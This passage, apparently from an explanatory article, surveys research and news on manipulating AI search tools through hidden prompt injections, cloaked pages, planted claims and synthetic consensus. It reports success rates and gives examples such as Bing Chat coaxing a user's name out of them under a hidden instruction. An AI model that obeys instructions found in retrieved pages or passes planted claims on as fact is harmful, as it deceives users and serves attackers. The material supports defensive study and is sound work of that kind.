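# Search index poisoning and hidden prompt injection against AI search tools

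## How can text on a web page change what an AI search tool says?

An AI search tool, such as ChatGPT search, Microsoft's Copilot or Google's AI Overviews, uses a language model to retrieve web pages and write an answer or summary from them. Anyone can try to change that answer by publishing a web page. Search index poisoning means publishing manipulated pages so that a search system will store them and return them for chosen queries. Hidden text is text in a page's code that software can read but a person viewing the page cannot see. The two are often combined, because hidden text has no effect until a search returns the page that contains it. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), which can be honest or deceptive, is marketers' term for writing web content so that AI search tools use and cite it more often.

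### From question to answer

In its guide for website owners, Google uses the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Google's model first generates several related queries, such as how to remove weeds with herbicides, how to remove them without chemicals and how to prevent them. Google calls this step query fan-out. Its ordinary ranking systems then fetch relevant pages from the search index, the stored collection of pages that Google searches. The system then merges the results of these parallel searches into one AI-written answer, according to Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, whose description was reported by Search Engine Journal. The answer includes links to supporting pages. Because of fan-out, a page can enter the answer through a query the user never typed.

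Many smaller systems choose texts that are similar in meaning to the query. In the usual design, which Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, software converts the query and every stored text into lists of numbers called embeddings, then keeps the few texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The stored texts are often fragments of pages. The test system in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of manipulation, cuts pages into fixed-size passages and retrieves three, five or ten of them.

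Page extraction is the step that turns a web page's code into the text given to the model. Developers do it in different ways. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, compared four common forms:

- plain text, with all the markup stripped out
- the HTML itself, including tags, scripts and comments
- the raw server response, which also includes the HTTP headers (lines of technical information that the server sends ahead of the page)
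- a snapshot taken after a browser has rendered the page

Whether an AI search tool gives its model the raw response or plain text affects which hidden instructions reach the model. For example, an instruction in an HTTP header is included in the raw response but lost when the response is converted to plain text.

The tool then combines the extracted text with the user's question and the developer's instructions, and the model writes its answer from all three.

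### One sequence of text

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's web page as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and predicts what should come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. Prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model has no such separation between data and instructions.

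Developers wrap each part of a model's input in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and a retrieved web page normally arrives as tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models go by these tags. They trained small classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which tag enclosed a piece of text, then supplied text whose style didn't match its tag. In one model, style outweighed the tag. When text sounded like a user but carried the tool-output tag, the classifiers gave it a probability of about 88% of being user text and about 9% of being tool output.

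Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else, so that the model follows them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. The attacker does not interact with the tool directly. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden line telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The recruiter asks for an ordinary assessment and doesn't know the instruction is there.

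A model may not obey instructions it finds on a web page. Developers train models to rank the developers' instructions above anything in retrieved text, and this training often works. But it only makes a model likely to refuse, and the model may still obey instructions worded in ways the training did not cover.

### How text hides, and why software passes it on

The simplest way to hide text is to print it in the colour of its background. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, lists many other methods that work in web pages, PDFs or both. An author can make the type tiny or transparent, cover it with an image, or position it beyond the edge of the page. Style rules can stop the browser from displaying an element, and a modified font can draw ordinary characters as blanks.

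Instructions can also be hidden in places that never appear on screen. Khodayari and colleagues found them on live sites in programmers' comments, in the metadata that supplies link previews, in structured data meant for search engines and in HTTP headers. With cloaking, the server sends one version of a page to a machine visitor and another to people or other machines, so even someone who inspects the page's code may find nothing wrong.

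These tricks work because a browser and a text extractor treat the same file differently. Saxton (2026) explains this difference in *Hidden prompts in web content*. A simple extractor reads the HTML and keeps the text nodes, which are the stretches of text between tags. It does not apply the style rules, so it keeps white text and paragraphs that those rules hide in a browser. It drops comments and image descriptions because they are not text nodes.

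The evidence on commercial products is patchy, and much of it comes from companies that sell services in this market.

- Writesonic, a marketing software company, tested six AI tools. Five of them read text in elements set not to display, and all six read text that other style rules had made invisible or transparent.
- OtterlyAI, which sells monitoring of AI search results, tried white text on a white background. Copilot and Claude retrieved it. Gemini found it only in its deep-thinking mode, and ChatGPT managed it in part.
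- Arcjet, a software company, got the opposite result from the page-fetching tool in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The tool consistently reported a visible marker and never reported one in an element set not to display.

Whether a trick works depends on the product and presumably changes over time, but repeated attempts on one product seem to give consistent results. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), a study of PDFs, found that each platform let a given trick through in most of its repeated trials or in none. An attacker who finds a gap can probably rely on it until the developer changes how the product extracts text. The study also found gaps that involve no hidden text, such as PDFs whose words reach the model in a different order from the one on screen.

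Office files have similar problems. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested ten widely used open-source extractors. One, markitdown, passed on nine kinds of content that a reader does not see, including speaker notes, hidden slides and text placed outside the slide. Two others dropped visible material such as footnotes and text boxes.

An extractor can avoid part of the problem by loading the page in a browser and keeping only the visible text, which is one of the two inputs that *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) prepared for its models. Just stripping the markup also removes the evidence that anyone hid the text, whereas a model given the HTML can detect that a sentence is in an invisible element. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed injected instructions more often in plain text than in any of the formats that keep the page's structure.

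### A fake page about bins

Saxton's own test shows the whole sequence on a small scale. In September 2026 he published a fake council page about ordinary bin collections and asked the multi-agent system he runs at home questions about it. He wrote up the results in October. On the page, a subscription cost £52 a year and a second bin £40, with Tuesday collections for northern areas and Thursday collections for southern ones.

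The page also contained six instructions for any AI assistant that read it. Saxton put them in an HTML comment, an element set not to display, white text on a white background, an image description, a one-pixel element and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. One instruction told the assistant to say that the subscription was free. The others told it to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address and start another agent.

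The extractor dropped the instructions in the comment and the image description. The other four reached the model as page text, with nothing to distinguish them from the collection days. A person saw a fee of £52, but the model also received an instruction, a few lines later, to call it free.

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. All three gave the correct price of £52, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and carried out none of them. He then checked the system and found no new file, task, email or agent.

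This is a good result from a very small test, with one page and one set of wordings. Saxton does not rely on it, because "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". He relies instead on separate software that blocks risky actions once an agent has read a web page. That software would not have corrected a wrong price, and if the model had told him the bins were free, no file or email would have revealed the error.

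### Instructions and claims

All six of Saxton's additions were instructions. Another author might have hidden a statement that the council had abolished the fee. This would be a planted claim, which is a false or unsupported statement, hidden or visible, written so that the model will treat it as evidence. A hidden instruction works only if the model departs from the user's task, but a model can repeat a planted claim while doing what the user asked, which is to report what the pages contain. Training the model to ignore commands in web pages does not help against planted claims, because they contain no commands.

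Mark Williams-Cook, a search consultant, ran a harmless version of this. He invented a clothing brand called DUCKYEA and published a page for it that displayed no address, according to Stan Ventures' *AI Models Show Limited Distinction for Schema Markup*. The address appeared only in structured data, which he had deliberately written in an invalid format. ChatGPT and Perplexity both gave the address when he asked for it, according to a summary of Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page*. The test was about as easy as possible because he had made up the brand, so no other page was likely to contradict his.

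In practice, planted claims usually have to compete with other claims, and the people who plant them write with that in mind. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that such text often attributes the false answer to officials or experts. One party can also create a synthetic consensus by publishing several pages that look independent and support the same claim, so a model that compares sources will find agreement. Planted claims can also appear in a page's visible text, where any competent extractor will pick them up.

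### What older search spam could not do

Hidden text is much older than AI search. In the blog post *SEO Mistakes*, Cutts, then a Google engineer, describes a gift-frame shop that filled its page with nearly invisible phrases about wedding decorations and Christmas presents so that the page would rank for those searches. Google's spam policies still ban hidden text, and the methods listed there (white text on a white background, text behind an image, text positioned off the screen, and a font size of zero) overlap heavily with Murray's list.

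Hidden text has lost most of its effect in ordinary search. John Mueller of Google said in 2023 that its systems were good at recognising and ignoring hidden text, Search Engine Roundtable reported. But he was speaking about ranking, and a page that ranks because of its visible content can still pass hidden text to whatever extractor an AI search tool uses.

A successful manipulation also achieves more than keyword spam did in ordinary search. Keyword spam moved a link up a list, but the searcher still saw competing results, chose one and could judge the page by its look and its publisher. An AI search tool chooses and reads the pages itself, then combines them into one answer in its own even tone. Greshake and colleagues described the model as a layer between people and information that is easy to manipulate and that people may trust too much. The links under the answer are a limited check,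 because a reader who follows one to a page with hidden text will not see the sentence that changed the answer. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate its AI-generated responses as well as its rankings.

### The chance of success

For one page and one query, the chance that a manipulation works is the product of three factors:

chance of success = retrieval × extraction × effect

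Retrieval is the chance that the search returns the page. Extraction is the chance that the manipulated text on a returned page survives conversion into text for the model. Effect is the chance that manipulated text that reaches the model changes the answer as its author wanted. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* names retrieval and effect as the two requirements of a poisoning attack. For web pages, extraction is a third requirement between them. Each chance is calculated only over the cases that passed the previous step, so the three can be multiplied.

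Here is an example with invented numbers. A page with a hidden instruction comes up for 10% of the relevant queries, 60% of the tools that fetch it pass the hidden text to the model, and the model then follows the instruction 5% of the time. The chance that a relevant query gets a manipulated answer is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.003. If AI search tools received 100,000 relevant queries a month, about 300 of the answers would be manipulated.

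Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the manipulation produced the outcome the attacker wanted. If they paste the text straight into the model's input, they assume that retrieval and extraction always succeed. In the invented example, they would report 5%, about seventeen times the attack's chance of success on the open web. Chang and colleagues found that most earlier evaluations had similarly assumed retrieval. When they placed ordinary malicious text in 11 standard document collections and ran natural queries, the search never returned it. Because that text was not designed to be found, the result does not extend to search index poisoning, in which attackers work to get their text retrieved.

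Saxton's test also assumed retrieval, since he directed his own system to the page. Four of the six instructions got through extraction, but none had any effect on any of the three routes. Williams-Cook used an invented brand name, which made retrieval almost certain, and both tools extracted his hidden address and repeated it.

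## What happened when people tried it on real search products?

In some tests on commercial products, the tester told the tool which page or site to read, while in others the tool had to find the page by searching. Naming the page makes retrieval almost certain, so success rates from the first kind of test are usually higher than an attacker could expect on the open web.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot, soon after its launch. It ran on GPT-4, and its sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in HTML comments on local copies of pages, then chatted with Bing Chat in the sidebar. This kept the instructions off the public web, but it also meant that the test didn't involve finding them through search.

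The sidebar passed the comments to the model, which followed the instructions in them. A simple text extractor would have dropped the comments. One instruction made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly. Another described a person with conservative or liberal views and told the model to agree with that person. The model's answers then leaned the same way on political topics the instruction had not mentioned.

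In one session, a researcher posing as a journalist asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked what they did for a living and whether they wrote under their real name, and later pressed them to open a link personalized with that name. The hidden instruction was to get the name without raising suspicion, and the model came up with the conversation itself. In most cases, it kept following the injected instruction for the rest of the session. It also followed instructions on a web page that Microsoft's filters would have blocked if the user had typed them.

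These were demonstrations, with selected transcripts and no success rates.

### Fake cameras against real brands

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) measured how often the attack worked in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They filled 50 dummy pages on one domain with made-up cameras, books and news stories. On some pages they hid an instruction, in white text at font size 1, to recommend only that page's product. Then they asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations.

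When two similar fake cameras competed and neither page had a hidden instruction, Copilot always recommended both. When one page had a hidden instruction, Copilot recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since Copilot already recommended both cameras every time, the attack worked by making it recommend the rival less often.

The researchers also tested fake cameras against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the fake cameras 34.0% of the time without a hidden instruction and 59.4% of the time with one. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

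This doesn't mean that an unknown seller could match Nikon by adding a line of white text, because the query listed the cameras by name and told Copilot which ones to look for on the test domain. No ordinary shopper would do that. The researchers chose this design partly to keep fake products out of other people's searches.

In one test that did not name the domain, the researchers added a footnote to their own laboratory's GitHub page, instructing the model to call that page the only trustworthy source about the lab. They then asked about the lab ten times with each of three models on Perplexity. Each model retrieved the page in seven or eight of its ten runs and repeated the claim every time it did. Bing Copilot gave a version of the claim in all five of its runs. But the page already ranked near the top for the lab's name, whereas most attackers would first have to get their pages retrieved.

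An attacker's page may not need to rank in Bing's top ten for Copilot to read it. Nestaas and colleagues asked Copilot about popular topics and compared the pages it read with Bing's ordinary rankings. In half of the searches, Copilot read at least one page ranked below the top ten.

A hidden instruction can also promote a site other than the one it is on. The researchers put one on an unrelated page to promote an invented newspaper and suppress its competitors. It worked on Copilot in at most 25% of trials, far less often than instructions on a product's own page did. In 80% of the successful trials, the answer did not mention the page that held the instruction, so a reader checking the links would not have found it.

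### When every seller attacks

Nestaas and colleagues then varied how many of four competing sellers used hidden instructions. A seller who started attacking raised its own recommendation rate, no matter how many rivals were already doing it. But when several sellers attacked, they all did worse than if none had.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all of them lose if everyone does so. Here is an example with invented numbers for two sellers, showing how often the tool recommends each:

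| | Seller B is honest | Seller B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A is honest** | A 80%, B 80% | A 30%, B 95% |
| **Seller A attacks** | A 95%, B 30% | A 50%, B 50% |

A does better by attacking whether B is honest (95% rather than 80%) or also attacks (50% rather than 30%). B faces the same choice, so both attack and both end up at 50% instead of 80%.

In the experiment, the sellers lost in different ways depending on the model. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks. Shoppers lose too, because they get no recommendation.

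### The Guardian's camera page

On 24 December 2024 The Guardian published Nick Evershed's article about its tests of OpenAI's recently launched ChatGPT search. The newspaper had built a fake page of camera reviews and asked ChatGPT about the camera. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT's answers reflected the reviews on the page. When the page also contained a hidden instruction to rate the product only positively, ChatGPT did so despite the negative reviews.

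Digital Watch's *Hidden vulnerabilities in ChatGPT search tool uncovered* reports that ChatGPT's search tool could summarise hidden positive content planted on a page even when the page had negative reviews.

The article also covered a separate case in which a security researcher found that ChatGPT could return malicious code from websites, according to The Star's *ChatGPT search is vulnerable, can easily mislead users* (2025). OECD's *ChatGPT Search Vulnerable to Manipulation via Hidden Text* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, links the code to a financial scam.

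Jacob Larsen, a cybersecurity researcher whom The Guardian consulted, warned that ChatGPT search as it stood could enable deceptive practices. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* reported that OpenAI did not comment on the specific case. Nestaas and colleagues had already manipulated Copilot and Perplexity, so the article was wrong to call this the first proven manipulation of a live AI search tool.

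### A page that only ChatGPT sees

The day before The Guardian's article appeared, the security company Tenable contacted OpenAI about a way to hide such pages. Tenable (2025) had found that ChatGPT's search tool sent identifiable HTTP headers when it requested a page. Tenable set up a website that served a page with injected instructions to any visitor sending those headers and a harmless page to everyone else.

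This form of cloaking helps with retrieval because Bing's crawler receives only the harmless page. The site can get indexed with ordinary content and serve the manipulated version only when ChatGPT opens the page. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory.

### Spam that had already worked on Google

In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much open-web spam AI search tools pick up when nobody points them at a page. They studied ten tools but ran this test on nine, leaving out Google's AI Overviews because it was not reliably available.

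The researchers searched Google for 11,800 popular or illicit terms and looked for spam in the top 50 results. From these they chose 1,000 pairs of a query and a spam page, 200 for each of five old spam techniques such as keyword stuffing, cloaking and link farms (networks of low-quality sites that link to each other). They ran each query three times on each tool. They counted an attack as successful if the tool's answer linked to the spam page.

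The tools stopped 99.78% of the attacks. On average they ran no search for 15.7% of the queries. When they did search, the spam page was missing from the results 98.2% of the time. When it was present, the tools left it out of the answer's references 85.2% of the time. The share that got through was therefore:

(1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.0022

That is about two attacks in every thousand, and retrieval stopped most of the rest.

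Much of this protection was accidental. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, in about seven out of ten of those cases because it misclassified the query as a statement. Most of the other tools reworded the query before searching. When Chen and colleagues sent reworded queries back to Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the spam page. The sample also made the tools look more resistant than they were. Every page in it had succeeded on Google for one particular query, so it would probably have done worse on any other system or with any other wording, even if it wasn't recognised as spam.

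A spammer could instead write pages to match the reworded queries. Chen and colleagues used 450 websites promoting invented brands to test this and six other techniques aimed at language models. Splitting the text into shorter paragraphs worked best on most tools, followed by filling the page with likely rewordings of the query.

The queries included an instruction to search only the researchers' domain, so the test sites competed only with each other. The published percentages are each technique's share of the successes, so they do not measure how often an attack would succeed. On Perplexity, for example, sites with short paragraphs made up 28% of the test sites retrieved, and unmodified sites made up 7%. Short paragraphs are hardly an attack, though, since an honest writer might use them to help readers. The ChatGPT and Gemini models refused to open the test sites.

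### A hot-dog contest that never happened

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a page with no hidden text could do what most of that spam had not. He published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. It cited a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked Germain first, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to be included.

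Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to the BBC article quoted in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*. Lily Ray, the search consultant who had tipped him off, had wondered whether her own site's strong reputation made such tricks easier. Germain's site had little traffic, so a strong reputation was evidently not necessary.

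Germain also invented a group of traffic officers famous for their Hula-Hooping. Scientific American's interviewer searched for them during the recording, and Google's AI Overview described two of them, with names and cities.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the hot-dog title by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris, but the tool she was trying to change still named Germain as champion. Germain attributes this to the several pages that now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, debunking a planted claim can strengthen it by adding to the pages that mention it.

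### An invented concept on ten tools

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, using visible posts with no hidden instructions. The researchers first recorded which sites ten Chinese and English-language AI search tools cited most. Many of these sites let anyone publish. Of 22 such platforms they tried, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

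In April 2026 the researchers published 27 articles on nine of the platforms that the tools often cited, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. The articles covered an invented technical concept, an invented product and an opinion on a subject that people already discussed online. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could tell when an answer had drawn on it. They then questioned all ten tools daily for a week.

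| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating its distinctive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages look high because they count only answers given from the day a tool first cited an article on that topic. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated its details. DeepSeek never cited any of the articles. A cited article did not always change the answer, especially for the product, where tools often linked to an article without using its claims.

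The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, such as foods, places and shops. Nine of them appeared in at least one tool's answers, and the most successful appeared in the answers of eight tools.

Where the researchers published mattered more than how many posts they published. In five paired comparisons on obscure travel destinations, the article on a frequently cited platform always appeared first. On rarely cited platforms, the quickest success took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week. Germain had more success on his personal site, but that site already existed, his query had almost no competition, and the two experiments covered different topics, so they don't show how much a site's history matters.

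Liu and colleagues deleted the articles after 11 days, but the Chinese tool Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later.

They also paid a GEO company $14 to promote another invented research topic. The company published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and within an hour of the last one, Doubao cited a post and repeated its made-up details. This single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often.

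### Why rare queries are easiest to capture

An AI search tool gives its model only a few pages. A new page on a common question must outrank thousands of established ones to be included, but when nobody has written about a question, almost any page with the right words is the best match available. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search trend for hot-dog-eating technology journalists is a flat line.

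Rarity also increases the page's effect once the model has read it. Five pages contradicting a planted claim would be a reason for the model to omit it or mention the dispute, but if there is only one page, nothing in the retrieved text contradicts the claim. Rarity therefore raises both the retrieval and effect terms of the formula.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the opinion topic, which already had plenty of coverage, did much worse than the invented concept. The results don't prove it, because the topics also differed in other ways, and the invented product, like the invented concept, had no earlier coverage but reached only three tools. This is perhaps because shoppers' questions bring in pages about rival products.

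An attacker who chooses a rare query also gets a small audience. A manipulation that works 60% of the time on a question people ask ten times a month changes six answers, whereas a 0.3% success rate on a common question changed 300 in the previous section's invented example. The most worthwhile attacks therefore likely target questions that few pages answer but that matter to the person asking, such as whether a small company is honest or a new product is safe. Query fan-out may also help the attacker, because it splits a common question into narrower ones with fewer competing pages.

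ThePrint describes a researcher who invented a disease and posted two papers about it online under a false name. One paper stated outright that it was made up. By mid-April 2024, Copilot was calling the disease "intriguing and relatively rare", Gemini was advising people to see an ophthalmologist about it, and Perplexity was saying it affected one person in 90,000.

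## How common is it, and which manipulations work on recent models?

Hidden instructions are rare on the open web, and recent models seldom obey the ones researchers have found there. Planted claims are much harder to count, and they work far more often in tests.

### Counting hidden instructions

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They searched 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 release of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After a largely manual review, they kept 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

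Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts (website addresses), because a site owner can add the same line to every page. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections.

Most of these had nothing to do with what a search tool says about a product or person. More than half tried to make the model produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers. Others forbade AI companies to reuse the page's text, or asked for a telltale reply that would expose a bot. Only 1,521, about one in ten, tried to manipulate reputation:

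| What the injection asked for | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion of a product or other content | 1,040 | 35 |
| Citation of the page as a source | 542 | 2 |
| Praise only | 502 | 85 |
| Links to a chosen site | 346 | 10 |
| Preference for a job candidate | 48 | 23 |

The rows add up to more than 1,521 because one injection could contain several requests. Nearly all the forced citations came from a single website, which repeated the same text on 540 pages. Demands for praise were fewer but came from many more sites, so they're probably the more common tactic.

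Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

The true number is certainly higher, because a phrase search misses unusual wording, most other languages, and cloaked pages that send the archive's crawler a harmless version. The search also skews the sample. The researchers found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but they had searched for commands of that kind, so they would mostly find those.

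This method cannot detect planted claims. A sentence calling a kettle the best-rated of the year contains no suspicious phrase and reads the same whether it is true or invented. Counting such claims would require checking the facts or finding out who wrote the page and why.

### Is it growing?

Google ran a similar search on several monthly Common Crawl snapshots and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. Cases in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

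That figure is weak evidence about AI search, because the injections Google labelled malicious were attempts to steal data or delete files. Google put search manipulation in a separate category and gave no trend for it. It also published no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Google found promotional injections on business websites, including an elaborate one that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. It adds that Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

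### A paid network with few readers

The best-documented coordinated campaign uses ordinary visible articles. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients. They first ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. They then checked what else the accounts behind those articles had promoted, and searched for those brand names to find more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients or sharing copied titles with other accounts.

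This led to 3,755 accounts on the publishing platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them and estimated that these accounts had published 466,357 promotional articles, about 300 times the number of reputation injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their much wider search. The two numbers measure different things, and Tang and colleagues did not check whether each article was false, so many may be undisclosed advertising rather than planted claims. Still, a search for hidden instructions would have missed nearly all of these articles.

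The typical article answers a shopper's question, such as which brand of liver tablets is best, with a ranking that puts the client first. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, these articles grew from 16% of promotional output in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese AI assistants were adding web search. The median Bilibili account had nine followers, too few for clients to pay to reach, so the articles were presumably meant for search engines and AI tools.

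The articles do reach AI search tools. Tang and colleagues put nine shopping questions to nine tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 pages that the tools cited. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Wenxin had the highest share written by network accounts, at 18%, and drew heavily on Baijiahao, which Baidu owns. The researchers chose the questions to match the network's campaigns, so these shares don't apply to shopping questions in general.

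It is less clear whether clients get what they pay for. In a second test of 14 other clients, the tools named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. But some clients would have appeared anyway, and those that published more articles were not named more often.

One campaign's claims showed up more clearly in AI answers. The network published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand, many of which described a hierarchy of makers with "one king and four queens" and made the brand king. Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs and cited a network article in one of those two. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

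### Do models obey the instructions already on the web?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found. They gave each of 13 models the pages in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when the pages were in plain text, which removes the signs that a sentence was hidden, and 1.1% when they were in HTML.

Errors complicate this comparison. About 20.3% of the HTML runs failed, against 0.7% of the plain-text runs, because the code of some pages was too long for some models. A model that produces no usable answer cannot obey an injection, so failures make HTML look safer than it is. Leaving out the failed runs gives:

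plain text: 3.9 ÷ (100 − 0.7) × 100 ≈ 3.9%

HTML: 1.1 ÷ (100 − 20.3) × 100 ≈ 1.4%

The gap shrinks a little but remains. Browser snapshots of the page, which keep much of its structure, support the same conclusion. Only 3.5% of the runs with snapshots failed, and the models obeyed 1.1% of the injections.

Small models followed injected instructions most often, in 4.2% of runs across all formats. Closed models such as GPT followed them in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. In six runs, a model output a warning that the page contained an injection and then followed the injection.

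These rates are for real-world injections, which are mostly crude. They count compliance with any instruction, including one to print random numbers, so they don't show how often a hidden request for praise would succeed.

### Thirteen models and six manipulations

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly compared hidden instructions with planted claims. Its test, SearchGEO, gave 13 models a search tool and 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The tool returned real search results, with one to three replaced by manipulated pages promoting an invented product or service. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended that product or service, even with a general caution such as advice to see a doctor.

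Each manipulation was therefore tried 13 × 44 = 572 times:

| Manipulation | Successes out of 572 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 2 | 0.3% |
| Hidden claim | 14 | 2.4% |
| Claim only in the search result's short description | 7 | 1.2% |
| Page from a forged authority | 81 | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus of three pages | 142 | 24.8% |
| Forged authority, plus a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 213 | 37.2% |

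With no manipulated pages, none of the models recommended the invented products.

The hidden instructions and hidden claims were in the same places on the same pages, so only the type of text differed. Claims worked better, but 8 of their 14 successes came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and they had no effect on eight other models. The difference between hidden text and visible pages that looked like good evidence was much larger. In 2024, by contrast, Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit instructions worked best on search engines.

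Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which teaches models to refuse commands, whereas planted claims contain none.

Success depended as much on the model as on the manipulation. Across all six conditions, it ranged from 0 of 264 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 83 of 264 (31.4%) on Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the product in 0.8% of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model than Gemini 3 Flash, still did so in 21.2%. Success also varied by subject. The forged authority with chained citations succeeded in 65.7% of trials on consumer technology but only 18.2% on finance.

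The two most resistant models seem to have avoided manipulation in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often identified the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched less and probably relied more on information from its training.

That would explain why GPT-5.4-mini did so badly in a smaller test on a subject it knew less about. Chen and colleagues asked models about add-ons for AI agents, and three planted pages recommended one that did not exist. Across 18 cases, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake add-on 17 times, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted it 16 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted it. The recommendation comes with an instruction to install the software, so the harm could go well beyond a bad purchase.

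Success rates also leave out answers that moved only partway toward the attacker's position. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 (agrees with a reference answer) to 1 (fully adopts the attacker's position). Of the 359 answers that resisted the forged-authority attack with chained citations, 54 still scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's answer without manipulated pages.

### One, two or three sources

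A further test on Gemini 3 Flash varied the number of planted pages. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page from the synthetic consensus, 55% with two, and 77% with three. Repeating one forged authority page two or three times made almost no difference, so the higher success rates apparently came from agreement between sources that looked different. Moving the planted pages down the list of results had no statistically significant effect.

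This makes synthetic consensus easy for an attacker to create. Three lower-ranked pages on different sites may influence the model more than one page at the top of the results. But Chen and colleagues ran this test only on their most vulnerable model, and the effect may be smaller on others.

### Moving a real business to first place

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested a more patient attacker. They asked two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours in real cities. They saved the web pages the models' search tools found, then chose a real business that a model had left out or ranked last.

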